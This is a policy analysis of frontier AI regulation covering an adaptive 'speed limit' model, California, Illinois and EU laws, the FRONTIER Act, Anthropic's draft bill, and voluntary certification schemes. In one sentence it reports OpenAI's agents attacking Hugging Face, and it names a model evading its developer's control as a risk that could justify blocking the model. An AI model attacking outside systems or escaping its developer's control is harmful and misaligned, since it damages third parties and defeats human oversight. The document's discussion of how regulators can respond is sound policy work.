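*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from waiting. In its model, one developer can expand a technology but cannot shrink it. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and has a convex payoff, so it likes risk more than society does. The regulator sets a legal maximum equal to the pace at which it would expand the technology if it were in charge. It changes the limit as evidence arrives and charges nothing to a developer that stays below it.

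Provably, no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than a speed limit on development, whatever the developer privately knows. A developer that chooses to go slower than the limit may have learned something worrying, or may want to keep the option of stopping. Because the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, society benefits from this caution. With a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

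Under this approach, the regulator doesn't need to discover the developer's secrets, which addresses the objection that regulators know less than developers. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also leaves out rival developers and countries, and they do not settle who should set the limits or how to enforce them. Amodei proposes a simple speed limit, in which a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to build its successor, but the length of the wait does not adjust to evidence.

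In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month, and an adaptive limit could have become stricter in response.

### What laws and bills require before release

Existing laws and the main federal proposals rely on disclosure and testing instead of taxes.

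| | Main duties of large developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 (law) | Similar to California's | Independent audits |
| EU AI Act (law) | Test the most capable models, and assess and reduce their risks | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Publish information about models and plan for severe risks | Licensed private verifiers |
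| Anthropic's draft (federal proposal) | Test models and publish the findings | Registered private evaluators |

The EU's penalties are the most likely to affect a large developer's decisions. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. But these fines apply only when a developer breaks a rule, so one that complies still pays nothing for the risk that remains.

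Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) calls it the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. An earlier draft proposed audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, a violation lasting a year could cost a developer up to $365 million.

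Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says the bill would judge developers by whether they adequately reduce catastrophic risk. That standard could be stricter than checking whether a company followed a plan it wrote itself. Fathom wants the government to have more power to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which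 could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

The word "imminent" may limit this power more than the $1 billion figure does. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average, but a judge might not call the danger imminent. A likely attack that would injure 51 people could qualify more easily. The draft is therefore better suited to stopping an imminent disaster than to making developers account for a small chance of a very large one.

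Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer that could choose its evaluator might still replace a strict one. Anthropic also has its own reason to want a judge involved, because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that the draft would bar any other department or official from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

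Both proposals would override some state laws. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

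The Democrats' victory in November makes the outcome harder to predict. They hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear and that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, so they can pass laws in more states, though a federal bill might later override those laws.

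### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball's 2025 proposal would make oversight voluntary. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not from those over harm a model caused on its own. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed similar protection in return for certification, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

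Several certifiers would compete, so they could try different methods and improve them faster than a government agency might. But they could also become lenient to attract customers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

The value of protecting certified developers from lawsuits depends on the lawsuits this prevents. If Weil is right that victims of misuse would rarely win under current law, they would lose little from this protection, but it would also give developers little reason to seek certification. Stricter liability would make certification more attractive, but victims would also give up more.

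Another weakness of a voluntary system is that the least careful developer can stay out and still cause a catastrophe that harms everyone.

### Whether rules can keep up, and who gains from them

Ball argues that the law should regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a threshold based on today's best model will soon cover ordinary ones. Rules for companies could also cover systems that developers use internally and never release. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act instead addressed the problem of outdated rules by making its main requirements expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would force Congress to review the rules, but they could lapse if Congress were deadlocked.

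Regulators may also find it harder to get reliable information as competition increases. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which established companies and the regulator both benefit from the existing technology, so both want only innovations that improve on it. Newcomers lose nothing if that technology is replaced, so they push for approval whenever they would profit from it. A regulator might therefore reasonably trust established companies more, but this would protect them from competition.

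The federal draft, like California's law, would apply its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a powerful model could fall below the limit because it has not yet sold anything. It would also have less to lose from a lawsuit than a large developer.
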